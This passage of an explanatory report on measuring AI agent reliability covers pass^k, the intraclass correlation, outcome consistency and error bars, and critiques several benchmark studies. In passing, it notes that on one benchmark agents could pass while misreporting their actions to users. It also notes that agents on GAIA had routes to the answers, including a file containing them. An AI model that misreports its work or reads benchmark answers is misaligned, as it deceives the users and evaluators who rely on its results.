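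More trials help, but even 16 can leave the estimate of pass^8 imprecise. Agarwal and colleagues tested a customer-support agent with simulated customers of different personalities, running each combination of task and personality 16 times. When customers wanted to check whether they could get a refund, pass^1 ranged from 0.88 to 0.94 across personalities, while pass^8 ranged from 0.23 to 0.50. The lower figures correspond to 14 successes in 16 trials and the higher figures to 15, so a difference of one trial makes the agent look twice as reliable with some personalities as with others.

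### Why the averaging comes last

Testers have to compute pass^k for each task first, then average the results across tasks. Raising the benchmark's average success rate to the power *k* usually gives a much smaller number.

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) provides an early example. It tested whether agents could reproduce the results of published papers from the original code and data. At the hardest level, an agent got only a README file with instructions, and had to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about its output. A GPT-4o agent attempted each of the 45 test tasks three times. Its pass^1 was 22.22% and its pass^3 was 8.89%, or four of the 45 tasks. Cubing the pass^1 would have given about 1%, or half a task.

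The calculation goes wrong because it treats every task as equally hard. The agent solved four tasks every time, ten on some attempts, and 31 never, so the four it always solved account for all of pass^3. An agent with a 22% chance on every task would almost never succeed three times in a row. (The paper's main text gives an average of 21.48% over the three runs, so the 22.22% may come from a single run, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The calculation also gives too low a result for *τ-bench*, where raising GPT-4o's average of 61.2% to the eighth power gives 2%, far below the almost 25% that Yao and colleagues measured.

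pass^k lies between the average success rate raised to the power *k* and the average success rate. It equals the lower limit when every task has the same success probability, and the upper limit when the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest.

Cubing the average success rate estimates the chance that an agent succeeds on three separately chosen tasks, rather than three times on the same task. Suppose two customers contact the agent in the four-task example, and the observed success rates are the true ones. If both bring the same randomly chosen task, the chance that both leave satisfied is 42%. If each brings a separately chosen task, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Pass^k describes repetitions of one task, such as a weekly report that an agent has to produce in the same way each time. For a queue of customers with unrelated requests, the average success rate raised to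 the power *k* is the better forecast. This is a second reason not to read a task's pass^8 as the chance that the agent will succeed for all of the next eight users.

### Twenty trials of 507 tasks

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, the largest application of pass^k among the benchmarks discussed here. It tests agents on business workflows, with 507 tasks in online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and two kinds of internal company support. In each trial, an agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a company database. The trial passes only if the final database exactly matches the expected one, so a duplicate support ticket would fail it. Thirty tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message. On the other 477, an agent can pass even if it misreports its actions to the user. Each model attempted each task 20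 times, for a total of 10,140 trials per model.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, with a pass^1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. The table compares it with three other models. The fourth column shows the share of tasks on which all 20 trials passed, calculated from the counts Li and colleagues publish.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^20 as reported | Tasks with 20 of 20 | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
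| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | 241 (47.53%) | 79.09% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 30.62% | 128 (25.25%) | 91.12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 46.89% | 231 (45.56%) | 71.01% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | 68 (13.41%) | 93.89% |

A team that can retry and check the results would do best with Kimi-K3, which solved 94% of the tasks at least once. A team that needs the same task done correctly 20 times would choose Opus 5 or Astra. GPT-5.4 has nearly the same average as Opus 5 but succeeded in every trial on little more than half as many tasks.

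The reported pass^20 scores depend on the choice of estimator. With 20 trials and *k* = 20, the unbiased formula gives a task 1 if every trial passed and 0 otherwise. A task with 19 successes scores 0 under the unbiased formula and 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, under the plug-in formula. Li and colleagues chose the plug-in formula, arguing that the unbiased one gives zero whenever a task has fewer than *k* successes and so can't distinguish well between models on difficult tasks.

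The unbiased estimate gives a task with 19 successes in 20 the same score as a task with none, but its scores are right on average over a large benchmark. If 100 tasks each have a true success probability of 0.95, the true pass^20 is 36%. About 36 of the tasks will pass all 20 trials and score 1, and the rest will score 0, so the average will be about 36%. The plug-in formula also gives those 36 tasks a score of 1, but it adds partial credit for tasks with 19 or 18 successes, which raises its expected result to 52%. The unbiased estimate is therefore the better choice for comparing models on 507 tasks. If a zero seems too harsh for a task with 19 successes, that is a reason to choose a smaller *k*. At *k* = 10, a task with 19 successes in 20 scores 0.50 and one with 18 scores 0.24.

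The reported score for Opus 5 also doesn't seem to come from the formula that the paper describes. It equals the model's share of perfect tasks to two decimal places. Opus 5 had mixed results on 160 other tasks, averaging about 12 successes in 20, and the plug-in formula would have added something for any task with close to 20 successes. The other three models in the table have reported scores above their shares of perfect tasks, as the plug-in formula would produce, so the score for Opus 5 is probably not comparable with theirs. If all four models are compared by their shares of perfect tasks, Opus 5 leads GPT-5.4 by 22 points instead of the reported 17, and Astra by 2 points instead of 0.6, but the order of the models stays the same.

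### Choosing k

The benchmarks in this section report pass^3, pass^8 and pass^20. These scores are not comparable because each requires a different number of trials to succeed. The next table shows how much that number affects the score for a single task.

| Success probability | 3 of 3 | 8 of 8 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51% | 17% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 43% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 66% | 36% |
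| 0.99 | 97% | 92% | 82% |

With *k* = 3, an agent that fails one time in five succeeds on all three trials more than half the time. With *k* = 20, pass^k separates agents that rarely fail from agents that almost never do, but it is close to zero for all other agents. As *k* increases, pass^k approaches the share of tasks on which the agent never fails.

The intended use is the best guide to choosing *k*. If an agent has to produce the same report every week for a quarter, the natural choice is *k* = 13, and a 90% chance of getting through the quarter without a failure requires a 99.2% chance of success on each report. If the intended use doesn't suggest a value, a tester can report pass^k for several values of *k*, as Yao and colleagues and Li and colleagues do in graphs. This requires no extra trials, because the same *n* trials provide an estimate for every *k* up to *n*.

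No unbiased estimate of pᵏ can be calculated from *n* trials when *k* is greater than *n*, because the expected value of anything calculated from *n* trials is a polynomial in *p* of degree at most *n*, whereas pᵏ has degree *k*. The plug-in formula will still return a number for pass^100 from five trials, but it assumes that the success rate in those five trials is the exact success probability, so a task with five successes would score 100%.

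It is sensible to keep *k* well below *n*, because a single failure halves a task's score when *k* is half of *n* and reduces it to zero when *k* equals *n*. Running more than *k* trials also reduces the standard error of pass^k, by an amount that depends on the mix of tasks.

### When trials are not independent

Both estimators assume that the trials of a task are independent and have the same success probability. Li and colleagues enforce this by giving every trial its own tool session and resetting the database. But a cache can break the assumption even when every trial starts from a clean state. If a model service stored its first response and returned it every time, five trials would all repeat the first, and pass^5 would equal pass^1 however erratic the agent was.

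When conditions change over time, the chance that every trial succeeds depends on when the trials are run. Suppose an agent always succeeds on good days and succeeds 60% of the time on bad days, perhaps because a slow model service makes it run out of time. If half of all days are bad, its average success rate is 80%. Eight trials on eight separately chosen days all succeed with a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17%. Eight trials on the same day all succeed with a probability of 51%, because a good day guarantees a perfect score. The first figure applies to a user who needs the task done once a day for eight days, and the second to a user who needs it done eight times in an afternoon. A tester who runs every trial on one day will get an estimate close to either 100% or 2%, and can't tell from the data that the estimate depends on the day.

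Faults outside the agent, such as infrastructure crashes, can end a perfect record. Li and colleagues count service errors as failures, though they first retry some of them up to five times. The simulated user may also spoil trials. It is told never to invent facts, but when the researchers had two language models check 19,390 of its replies, the models flagged 6.3% as containing a contradiction or unsupported claim that could affect the outcome. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they examined, so the true rate may be nearer 3%. The models flagged 10.4% of replies in conversations with GPT-5.4 and 1.7% in those with Opus 5. Part of the gap between these two models in pass^20 could come from the simulated user's errors, although nobody has measured how many trials they changed.

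Dependence between trials is also a separate issue from whether the test resembles real use. A simulated customer who follows one set of instructions varies less than real customers do, and *p* may be lower with real customers. If so, even a perfect estimate of pass^k on the test would be too optimistic for real use.

### What counts as a success

Some benchmarks grade trials on a scale, so their pass^k also depends on the score a trial needs to pass. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on up to 300 tasks, with three trials per task. Its score combines how much of the task the agent completed with how well it recovered from tool errors, and breaking a safety rule can reduce the score to zero. A trial passes if it scores above 0.75, and a task counts towards Pass^3 if all three trials pass.

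Under this rule, a task with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.74 fails and a task with three scores of 0.76 passes, although the first has a higher average (0.88 compared with 0.76). The top model also differed between the two kinds of measure. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Pass^3, at 70.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score.

For tasks that an agent usually passes, moving the threshold changes pass^k more than the average pass rate. If a slightly lower threshold raised a task's success probability from 0.8 to 0.9, pass^1 would rise by 10 percentage points and pass^3 by about 22. A tester can check for this by recalculating the results at a few thresholds, without running new trials.

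Agarwal and colleagues had language models score each conversation, with 0.70 as the passing score. The agent narrowly failed with 0.685 when an impatient customer made a simple request for recent transactions. When they ran the same combination of request and customer 16 more times and checked only whether the agent had reached the goal, it succeeded every time. These results don't contradict each other, because the judges were also grading the quality of the conversation. But a pass^k based on the judges' scores could be very different from one based on the goal.

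Thresholds also affect how to interpret tests under difficult conditions. When Ye and colleagues deliberately caused tool errors such as timeouts, Pass@3 remained fairly stable while Pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points. This is probably mostly because agents could still recover from the errors on some attempts but not on all of them. The scoring rule may also have contributed. An agent automatically gets full marks for recovery when no tool fails, so adding errors can only lower that part of its score. Some trials may have dropped below the 0.75 threshold even though the agent completed as much of the task as before.

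### Unit tests are not trials

For coding benchmarks, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pass@k* against using the number of unit tests as *n* and the number that passed as *c*. Unit tests are small automated checks of whether code behaves correctly, and a single attempt at a programming task may face dozens of them.

In one example, two agents each submit one program. The first passes four of ten tests and the second passes two of five, so both pass 40%. With these counts, the pass@5 estimator gives 0.976 for the first agent and 1.000 for the second. The second agent scores higher only because it has fewer tests, and both scores are close to perfect although neither program works.

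Unit tests can't replace trials because they all examine the same piece of code. One mistake may cause several tests to fail, and they don't show what the agent would write on another attempt. Counting tests as trials would distort pass^k. A program that passes nine of ten tests would get a pass^5 of 50%, even though the only trial failed.

In a simulation with three invented agents, ten tasks and eight attempts per task, Jiang and colleagues found that the shortcut produced pass@5 scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while using the attempts as trials gave 0.00 to 0.12. They describe the shortcut as current practice, but a simulation can only show how large the error is, not how many benchmarks use the shortcut. They also had a real coding agent attempt five tasks from SWE-bench Verified once each. Its code passed an average of 80% of each task's tests, but it solved only one of the five tasks.

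The corrected measure has an unfortunate name, "reliability@k", because it is still the chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds in one of eight attempts has a reliability@5 of 0.63, a pass^1 of 0.13 and a pass^5 of zero. Readers should check the formula for any unfamiliar reliability score to see whether the score rises or falls as *k* increases.

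## Separating consistency from average success

An agent's pass^k can rise because the agent fails less often, or because the same number of failures falls on fewer tasks. The score alone doesn't show which happened, but when *k* is 2, one line of algebra separates the two effects.

### Splitting pass^2 into a mean and a variance

Let *m* be the mean of the success probability *p* over all tasks, and let *v* be its variance across tasks, which is the average squared distance between *p* and *m*. For one task, the chance that two trials both succeed is p². Writing *p* as *m* + (*p* − *m*) and squaring gives

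p² = m² + 2m(p − m) + (p − m)².

In the average over tasks, the middle term disappears because the distances above and below the mean cancel, and the last term becomes *v*. Therefore

pass^2 = m² + v.

If the observed rates in the four-task example were the true ones, *m* would be 0.5 and *v* would be 0.17. Then *m*² + *v* would be 0.25 + 0.17 = 0.42, which is the plug-in estimate from the previous section.

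Two agents can both average 50% and differ in consistency. A coin-flip agent has *p* = 0.5 on every task, so *v* is 0 and pass^2 is 25%. An all-or-nothing agent has *p* = 1 on half the tasks and *p* = 0 on the rest, so *v* is 0.25 and pass^2 is 50%. With four trials the gap widens, because the coin-flip agent's pass^4 is 6% and the all-or-nothing agent's is still 50%. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, both agents fail about 50 tasks per run, but the all-or-nothing agent fails the same 50 each time.

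At a constant average, then, a higher pass^2 means that the same number of failures is concentrated in fewer tasks. This concentration also lowers pass@2, the chance that at least one of two trials succeeds. Because pass@2 = 2m − pass^2, each point added to pass^2 reduces pass@2 by a point. The coin-flip agent solves 75% of tasks within two attempts, while a second attempt never helps the all-or-nothing agent.

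Users benefit from concentration when they can find out which tasks the agent does well and delegate only those, as with task A in the first section. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) adds that failures on a fixed set of tasks are easier to debug. It also describes an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts. Customers in identical circumstances get different answers, which could damage the airline's reputation or expose it to legal claims.

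Failures concentrated in particular tasks are a problem for someone who can check each result and try again, because retries only work when failures are spread out. The concentration makes no difference to someone who submits each task once and can't predict which will fail. It can also be unfair, since customers with a request that the agent never handles correctly won't get it resolved however often they ask.

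### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) measures concentration on a scale from 0 to 1. Psychologists and medical researchers use it to check whether a test gives the same person similar scores on different occasions. Here, tasks replace people and trials replace occasions.

If we pick a task at random and run one trial, the pass-or-fail outcome has a variance of m(1 − m). Part of this is *v*, the variation between tasks. The rest is the average of p(1 − p), which is the trial noise within tasks. The ICC is the share that comes from differences between tasks:

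ICC = v / (m(1 − m)).

It is 0 for the coin-flip agent and 1 for the all-or-nothing agent. For the four-task example it is 0.17/0.25, or 0.68. Substituting it into the formula for pass^2 gives

pass^2 = m² + ICC × m(1 − m),

so the ICC shows where pass^2 lies between the two limits from the previous section, m² and *m*. After one success on a task, the chance that a second trial also succeeds is m + ICC × (1 − m). In the four-task example this is 84%, compared with 50% for a task about which we know nothing.

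The mean and the ICC determine pass^2 but not pass^k for larger *k*. Suppose one agent has *p* = 0.75 on half its tasks and 0.25 on the other half. Another has *p* = 1 on an eighth of its tasks, 0 on an eighth and 0.5 on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.5 and an ICC of 0.25, but pass^8 is 5% for the first agent and 13% for the second. A user who needs eight successes in a row should look at pass^8.

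The ICC also depends on the benchmark. Removing tasks A and D from the four-task example lowers it from 0.68 to 0.36, although the agent hasn't changed and still averages 50%.

### Sixty-four trials per question

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, proposed that testers report the ICC alongside accuracy. They used all 165 questions in the validation set of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that may require web browsing, calculation or reading files. They also used a random sample of 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, a benchmark where answers combine facts from several documents. They ran each question 64 times. A language model compared the answers with the correct ones, and any trial longer than 120 seconds counted as a failure.

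On GAIA they tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, at each of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

| GAIA level | Questions | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o ICC | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 86 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 26 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

On FRAMES, eight model setups had ICCs between 0.50 and 0.74. GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy, 77.3%, and the lowest ICC.

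The researchers also calculated the ICC from smaller numbers of trials to see how many a stable estimate needs. For GPT-4o on Level 3, the ICC fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64, which they attribute to regression to the mean. They conclude that a stable estimate needs 8 to 16 trials on Levels 1 and 2 and about 32 on Level 3.

Most of the fall comes from their formula, which uses the variance of the observed success rates as an estimate of *v*. Because of trial noise, observed rates differ between tasks even when *p* is the same. With *n* trials per task, this noise adds the within-task variance divided by *n* to the estimate. Subtracting that amount brings the two-trial estimates to within 0.02 of the 64-trial values for five of the six combinations of model and level. The exception is GPT-4o on Level 3, where the corrected two-trial estimate is 0.20 instead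 of 0.30. That level has only 26 questions, and GPT-4o rarely answers any of them correctly.

A tester can avoid the problem by computing pass^2 with the unbiased formula, then subtracting m² and dividing the result by m(1 − m). For the four-task example, this gives an ICC of 0.60 instead of 0.68. More trials and tasks still make the estimate more precise, but a small number of trials no longer inflates it.

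### Does a trustworthy gain have to raise the ICC?

Mustahsan and colleagues claim that when a developer replaces one agent inside a larger system with another, an improvement in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC also improves. They reason that the rest of the system can't rely on a component that behaves unpredictably.

The all-or-nothing agent provides a counterexample. Suppose a developer improves it so that *p* rises from 0 to 0.5 on the tasks it always failed and stays at 1 on the others. Average success rises from 50% to 75%, and pass^2 rises from 50% to 62.5%. But the ICC falls from 1 to 0.33, because the agent now succeeds only sometimes on half the tasks.

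A high success rate doesn't guarantee a high ICC. An agent with *p* = 0.99 on every task has an ICC of 0, because its success rate doesn't vary between tasks. On the scale that the paper borrows from clinical research, anything below 0.5 is "poor reliability". The paper says that a low value may mean the tasks don't vary enough in difficulty, but its rule for replacing agents doesn't account for this.

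Following the claim would also lead to the wrong choice of model on the paper's own data. On FRAMES, GPT-5 with search had a much lower ICC than GPT-4o with search (0.50 compared with 0.74). Yet its pass^2, calculated by adding m² and the published variance between tasks, is about 69%, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 is more erratic, with two trials disagreeing on about 17% of questions, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. But both trials fail on only about 14% of questions for GPT-5, compared with 31% for GPT-4o, so most systems would be better off with GPT-5.

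The ICC can also rise when trial noise rises. On GAIA Level 3, the ICC was twice as high for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o, and Mustahsan and colleagues call GPT-5 dramatically more consistent. Yet two trials by GPT-5 would disagree on about 19% of the questions, compared with about 9% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o fails nearly every question, so its outcomes vary little between trials, but they also vary little between questions. The ICC is the variance between questions divided by the sum of both variances, so it can be low even when trials rarely disagree. GPT-5 is clearly the better agent here because it succeeds far more often.

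### Princeton's outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measure trial noise directly. Their outcome consistency for one task is

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the observed success rate *c*/*n*. The benchmark's score is the average over tasks. A task scores 1 if its trials all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. With five trials, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04.

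The formula treats success and failure alike, so consistent failure scores as high as consistent success. A task with one success in five trials scores the same as a task with four, and an agent that fails every trial of every task gets a perfect 1. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails the rest also scores 1, whether it succeeds on 20% of tasks or 80%.

Outcome consistency is one of the project's twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Robustness here means performing as well when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user rephrases the request. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers tested 15 models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. They left out another 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found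 errors in them. They ran each model five times on each task, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it.

They report that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action across trials but in a different order. Most coped well with tool failures, but some remained sensitive to rewording.

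Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows how little outcome consistency reveals by itself. Two of its 15 agents have nearly the same score:

| Average success rate | Outcome consistency | Implied pass^2 (plug-in) |
|---|---|---|
| 79.1% | 0.81 | 74% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 39% |
| 16.7% | 0.80 | 12% |

The last column gives pass^2 as the average success rate minus a quarter of the shortfall from perfect consistency, which follows from (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). This assumes that the tracker averages success and consistency over the two benchmarks in the same way. The agent that succeeds 16.7% of the time looks almost as consistent as the one that succeeds 79.1% of the time, and much more consistent than the one that succeeds half the time.

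This affects two of the project's findings. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time, which is the explanation the researchers give for some models that were more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions. A model that goes from mostly failing to mostly succeeding can end with the same outcome consistency it started with, so its successes may have become more repeatable even if the trend is flat. The overall reliability score is even less informative about repeated success, because outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself an average over outcomes, the path the agent took and the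 resources it used.

Older figures for this metric are not comparable with current ones. The formula in Princeton's *Methodology* divided the variance of a task's outcomes by p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate. Pass-or-fail outcomes always have that largest variance, so every task with mixed results scored 0, whether it had one failure in five runs or three. The benchmark score was therefore the share of tasks whose runs all had the same outcome. Princeton corrected the formula after four readers pointed out the mistake. It attributed the error to using *n* − 1 instead of *n* in calculating the variance, but changing that alone would still have given every mixed task 0. The new formula works because it divides by 0.25, the largest variance possible across all success rates.

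Scores from different numbers of trials aren't quite comparable either. A task with *p* = 0.5 should score 0, but five trials can't split evenly. The closest possible split, 3–2, scores 0.04, and more lopsided splits raise the expected score to 0.20.

The corrected tracker includes models released up to May 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest average success rate is 80.0%. The highest overall reliability score is 0.87, from an agent with an average success rate of 74.6%. Princeton found that the new models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The update also closed three routes by which agents could find GAIA's answers, including a file containing them and online copies of the benchmark.

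### Variation and the length of a task

A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step succeeds with probability 0.98 and one error ruins the task, the agent completes 85% of attempts at an 8-step task, 52% at 32 steps and 13% at 100 steps. Trial noise, p(1 − p), where p is the completion rate, is 0.13, 0.25 and 0.12 respectively. It rises until the agent fails about half the time, then falls as failures become more common.

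Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, studied the effect of task length using 396 tasks in programming, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, for 23,392 completed trials. In the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium, 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones. The effect of length depended on the type of task. A partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

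The researchers conclude that success declines faster as tasks get longer than it would if every step had the same independent chance of failure. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks need four times as many steps, it should succeed on 33% of them (0.758⁴), but it succeeded on 22.2%. The factor of four is an assumption, and the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while programming tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of 10,664 trajectories, found an ordinary geometric decline, in which each added step multiplies the chance of success by about the same factor, so the exact shape of the decline is still unsettled.

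To measure how variation changes with task length, Khanal and colleagues calculate a "variance amplification factor", the variance of success rates on long and very long tasks divided by the variance on short and medium ones. The four models with the best results on longer tasks had ratios of 2.37 to 2.60, and the other six had ratios of 1.26 or less. They therefore interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability. They argue that strong models sometimes succeed on long tasks and sometimes fail, while weak models fail nearly all of them and have no variation to amplify. They advise choosing models that have both a high success rate on long tasks and a high ratio.

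The argument about weak models is sound, but the ratio doesn't measure run-to-run variation. It uses variance across tasks, so a model that solves the same 80% of long tasks on every run and always fails the rest would have a high ratio with no run-to-run variation. Most of the pattern also follows from the average success rates. If *m* is the average success rate, the total variance of a pass-or-fail outcome is *m*(1 − *m*), which is largest when *m* is 50%. The table compares the published ratio with the one this expression gives.

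| Model | Short and medium | Long and very long | Ratio from averages alone | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

MiniMax's success rate fell towards 50%, which raised its variance, while Llama's fell from 18% towards zero, which lowered it. A model that dropped from 99% on shorter tasks to 50% on longer ones would have a ratio of about 25, far higher than any in the study, while one that stayed at 99% would have a ratio of 1, so choosing the model with the higher ratio would mean choosing the worse one. The two groups of models are also less clearly separated than the researchers claim. They write that the confidence intervals of the top four don't overlap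 with those of the others, but three of the four overlap slightly with Qwen3 32B's.

A tester could answer the original question more directly by using the three trials per task to report, for each task length, the share of tasks the agent completed in all three trials, in only some, and in none. As tasks get longer, the share completed in only some trials should grow if length makes the agent more erratic, while the share never completed should grow if longer tasks are simply too hard.

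### What to report together

Each measure in this section can mislead when it appears alone, as a few hypothetical agents show.

| Success probability | pass@1 | pass^2 | ICC | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every task | 0% | 0% | undefined | 1.00 |
| 0.1 on every task | 10% | 1% | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 on every task | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1.00 |
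| 1 on half, 0.5 on half | 75% | 62.5% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 on every task | 90% | 81% | 0 | 0.64 |

The agent with *p* = 0.9 on every task has the best chance of succeeding twice, but its ICC is 0 and its outcome consistency is the same as that of an agent that fails nine times in ten.

Testers should therefore always report the average success rate m (pass@1) alongside pass^k for the number of repetitions that the intended use requires. If they also report pass^2, readers can calculate the variance in success rates across tasks, which is pass^2 − m², and divide it by m(1 − m) to get the ICC. They can also calculate the probability that two trials of the same task disagree, which is 2(m − pass^2). This probability measures trial noise directly and is easier to understand than the ICC or outcome consistency. When comparing two agents, a higher pass^2 with the same pass@1 means that failures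 are more concentrated in particular tasks. If both are higher, the agent fails less often and also succeeds twice on more tasks.

The most useful addition is the number of tasks with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *n* successes. In the four-task example, one task each had 0, 1, 4 and 5 successes out of 5. Readers can use these counts to calculate every measure above and see how many tasks had mixed results. The counts don't identify the tasks, so readers also need the results for each task to tell whether failures moved from one task to another.

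## Putting error bars on a repeated-trial score

The agent in the four-task example averaged 50% over five runs. The standard error is about 7 percentage points when that score is used to estimate the agent's average on those same four tasks, and about 24 points when it is used to estimate the agent's average on other tasks of the same kind. Testers have to decide which average they are estimating before they can put an error bar on the score.

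### One formula for task noise and trial noise

Suppose the benchmark's *M* tasks are independent draws from a large population of similar tasks. As before, *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of the success probability *p*, but now over that population. Let *q* be the mean of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures how much the outcome varies between trials of the same task.

The observed average can differ from *m* because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that are easier or harder than most for this agent. Even if a tester knew *p* exactly for every task, the average of *p* over *M* tasks would still have variance *v*/*M*.

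Luck in the trials adds to this. On a task with success probability *p*, the observed rate over *n* trials has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Over the population of tasks this averages *q*/*n*, and taking the mean of *M* tasks divides it by *M*. Good and bad luck cancel out on average whichever tasks the benchmark contains, so the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add:

variance of the average score = v/M + q/(Mn).

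The standard error is the square root of this. Running more trials per task shrinks only the trial noise, q/(Mn), while adding tasks shrinks both the trial noise and the task noise, v/M.

With one trial per task, the formula reduces to the familiar m(1 − m)/M, because *v* and *q* sum to m(1 − m). Many people use that formula to judge whether a second run would give a similar score, but it includes task noise, so it overstates the variation between runs. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% on 500 coding tasks, it gives a standard error of 2.2 points, while the ten runs by Bjarnason and colleagues had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

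The intraclass correlation (ICC) from the previous section determines how much repeated trials can reduce the variance of the score. With *n* trials per task, the variance is ICC + (1 − ICC)/n times what it is with one trial. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case where *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the ICC one third. Two trials per task then reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of trials can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Repetition may help even less when evaluating agents. GPT-5's ICC on the easiest level of GAIA was 0.77, so unlimited trials would reduce the variance by only 23% and the standard error by 12%.

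Miller also warns testers not to lower the sampling temperature to remove trial noise, because doing so can increase task noise. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and *p* is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, every *p* above 0.5 becomes 1 and every *p* below it becomes 0. The trial noise disappears, but *v* triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more trials can't reduce it.

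### When task noise drops out

If a claim covers only the benchmark's own tasks (NIST's "benchmark accuracy"), there is no task noise, and the variance is q/(Mn), with *q* averaged over those tasks. A researcher checking a published score can use this formula, as can a company testing whether an agent can still complete a fixed list of its workflows. The variance for a claim that an agent is good at customer service includes both terms, because the claim also covers tasks outside the benchmark.

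The untrained baseline in Milletarì and Kundu's banking-support comparison averaged 47.9% on 104 tasks, with a standard error of 3.0 points. With 20 trials per task, trial noise could account for at most 1.1 points, even if every task had a success probability of 50%. Nearly all the uncertainty therefore comes from having only 104 tasks, and thousands more trials on the same tasks would barely reduce it.

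Including task noise assumes that the tasks were sampled at random, which is rarely true of benchmarks. Miller treats the questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" population. Milletarì and Kundu note that this is a modelling assumption and that deliberately selected or related tasks may need a different model. Benchmark designers often choose tasks because they are difficult, varied or easy to grade. For such a benchmark, v/M is a rough guide to how much the score might change if the same designers wrote a new set of tasks. It does not measure how the benchmark's tasks differ from the ones users will bring.

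Sometimes the tasks really are a random sample. Mustahsan and colleagues tested models on 50 questions drawn at random from the 824 in FRAMES, so the task noise in their scores comes from sampling a real population. This noise is about 6% smaller than v/M because the sample contains 6% of that population.

### Why 400 trials are not 400 tasks

Running 20 tasks 20 times each produces 400 outcomes, but treating them as results from 400 separate tasks gives the wrong standard error. Milletarì and Kundu simulated this case. They drew 20 success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, generated the trials, and got an average of 48.25%. They then calculated the standard error in three ways.

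| Calculation | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task noise and trial noise | 0.073 | 34% to 63% |
| Trial noise only | 0.020 | 44% to 52% |
| All 400 trials treated as independent tasks | 0.025 | 43% to 53% |

The pooled calculation in the last row gives an interval that is too wide for a claim about these 20 tasks and far too narrow for a claim about tasks of this kind. In this simulation the population average is 50%, and all three intervals happen to contain it. But if we repeated the simulation with new tasks each time, the pooled "95%" interval would contain the average only about 53% of the time.

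Pooling understates the standard error by more as the tester runs more trials per task. With 100 trials of each of the 20 tasks, the pooled standard error would fall to about 0.011, while the correct one would stay near 0.065. The correct standard error is √(1 + (n − 1) × ICC) times the pooled one, so pooling is harmless only when there is one trial per task or every task has the same success probability.

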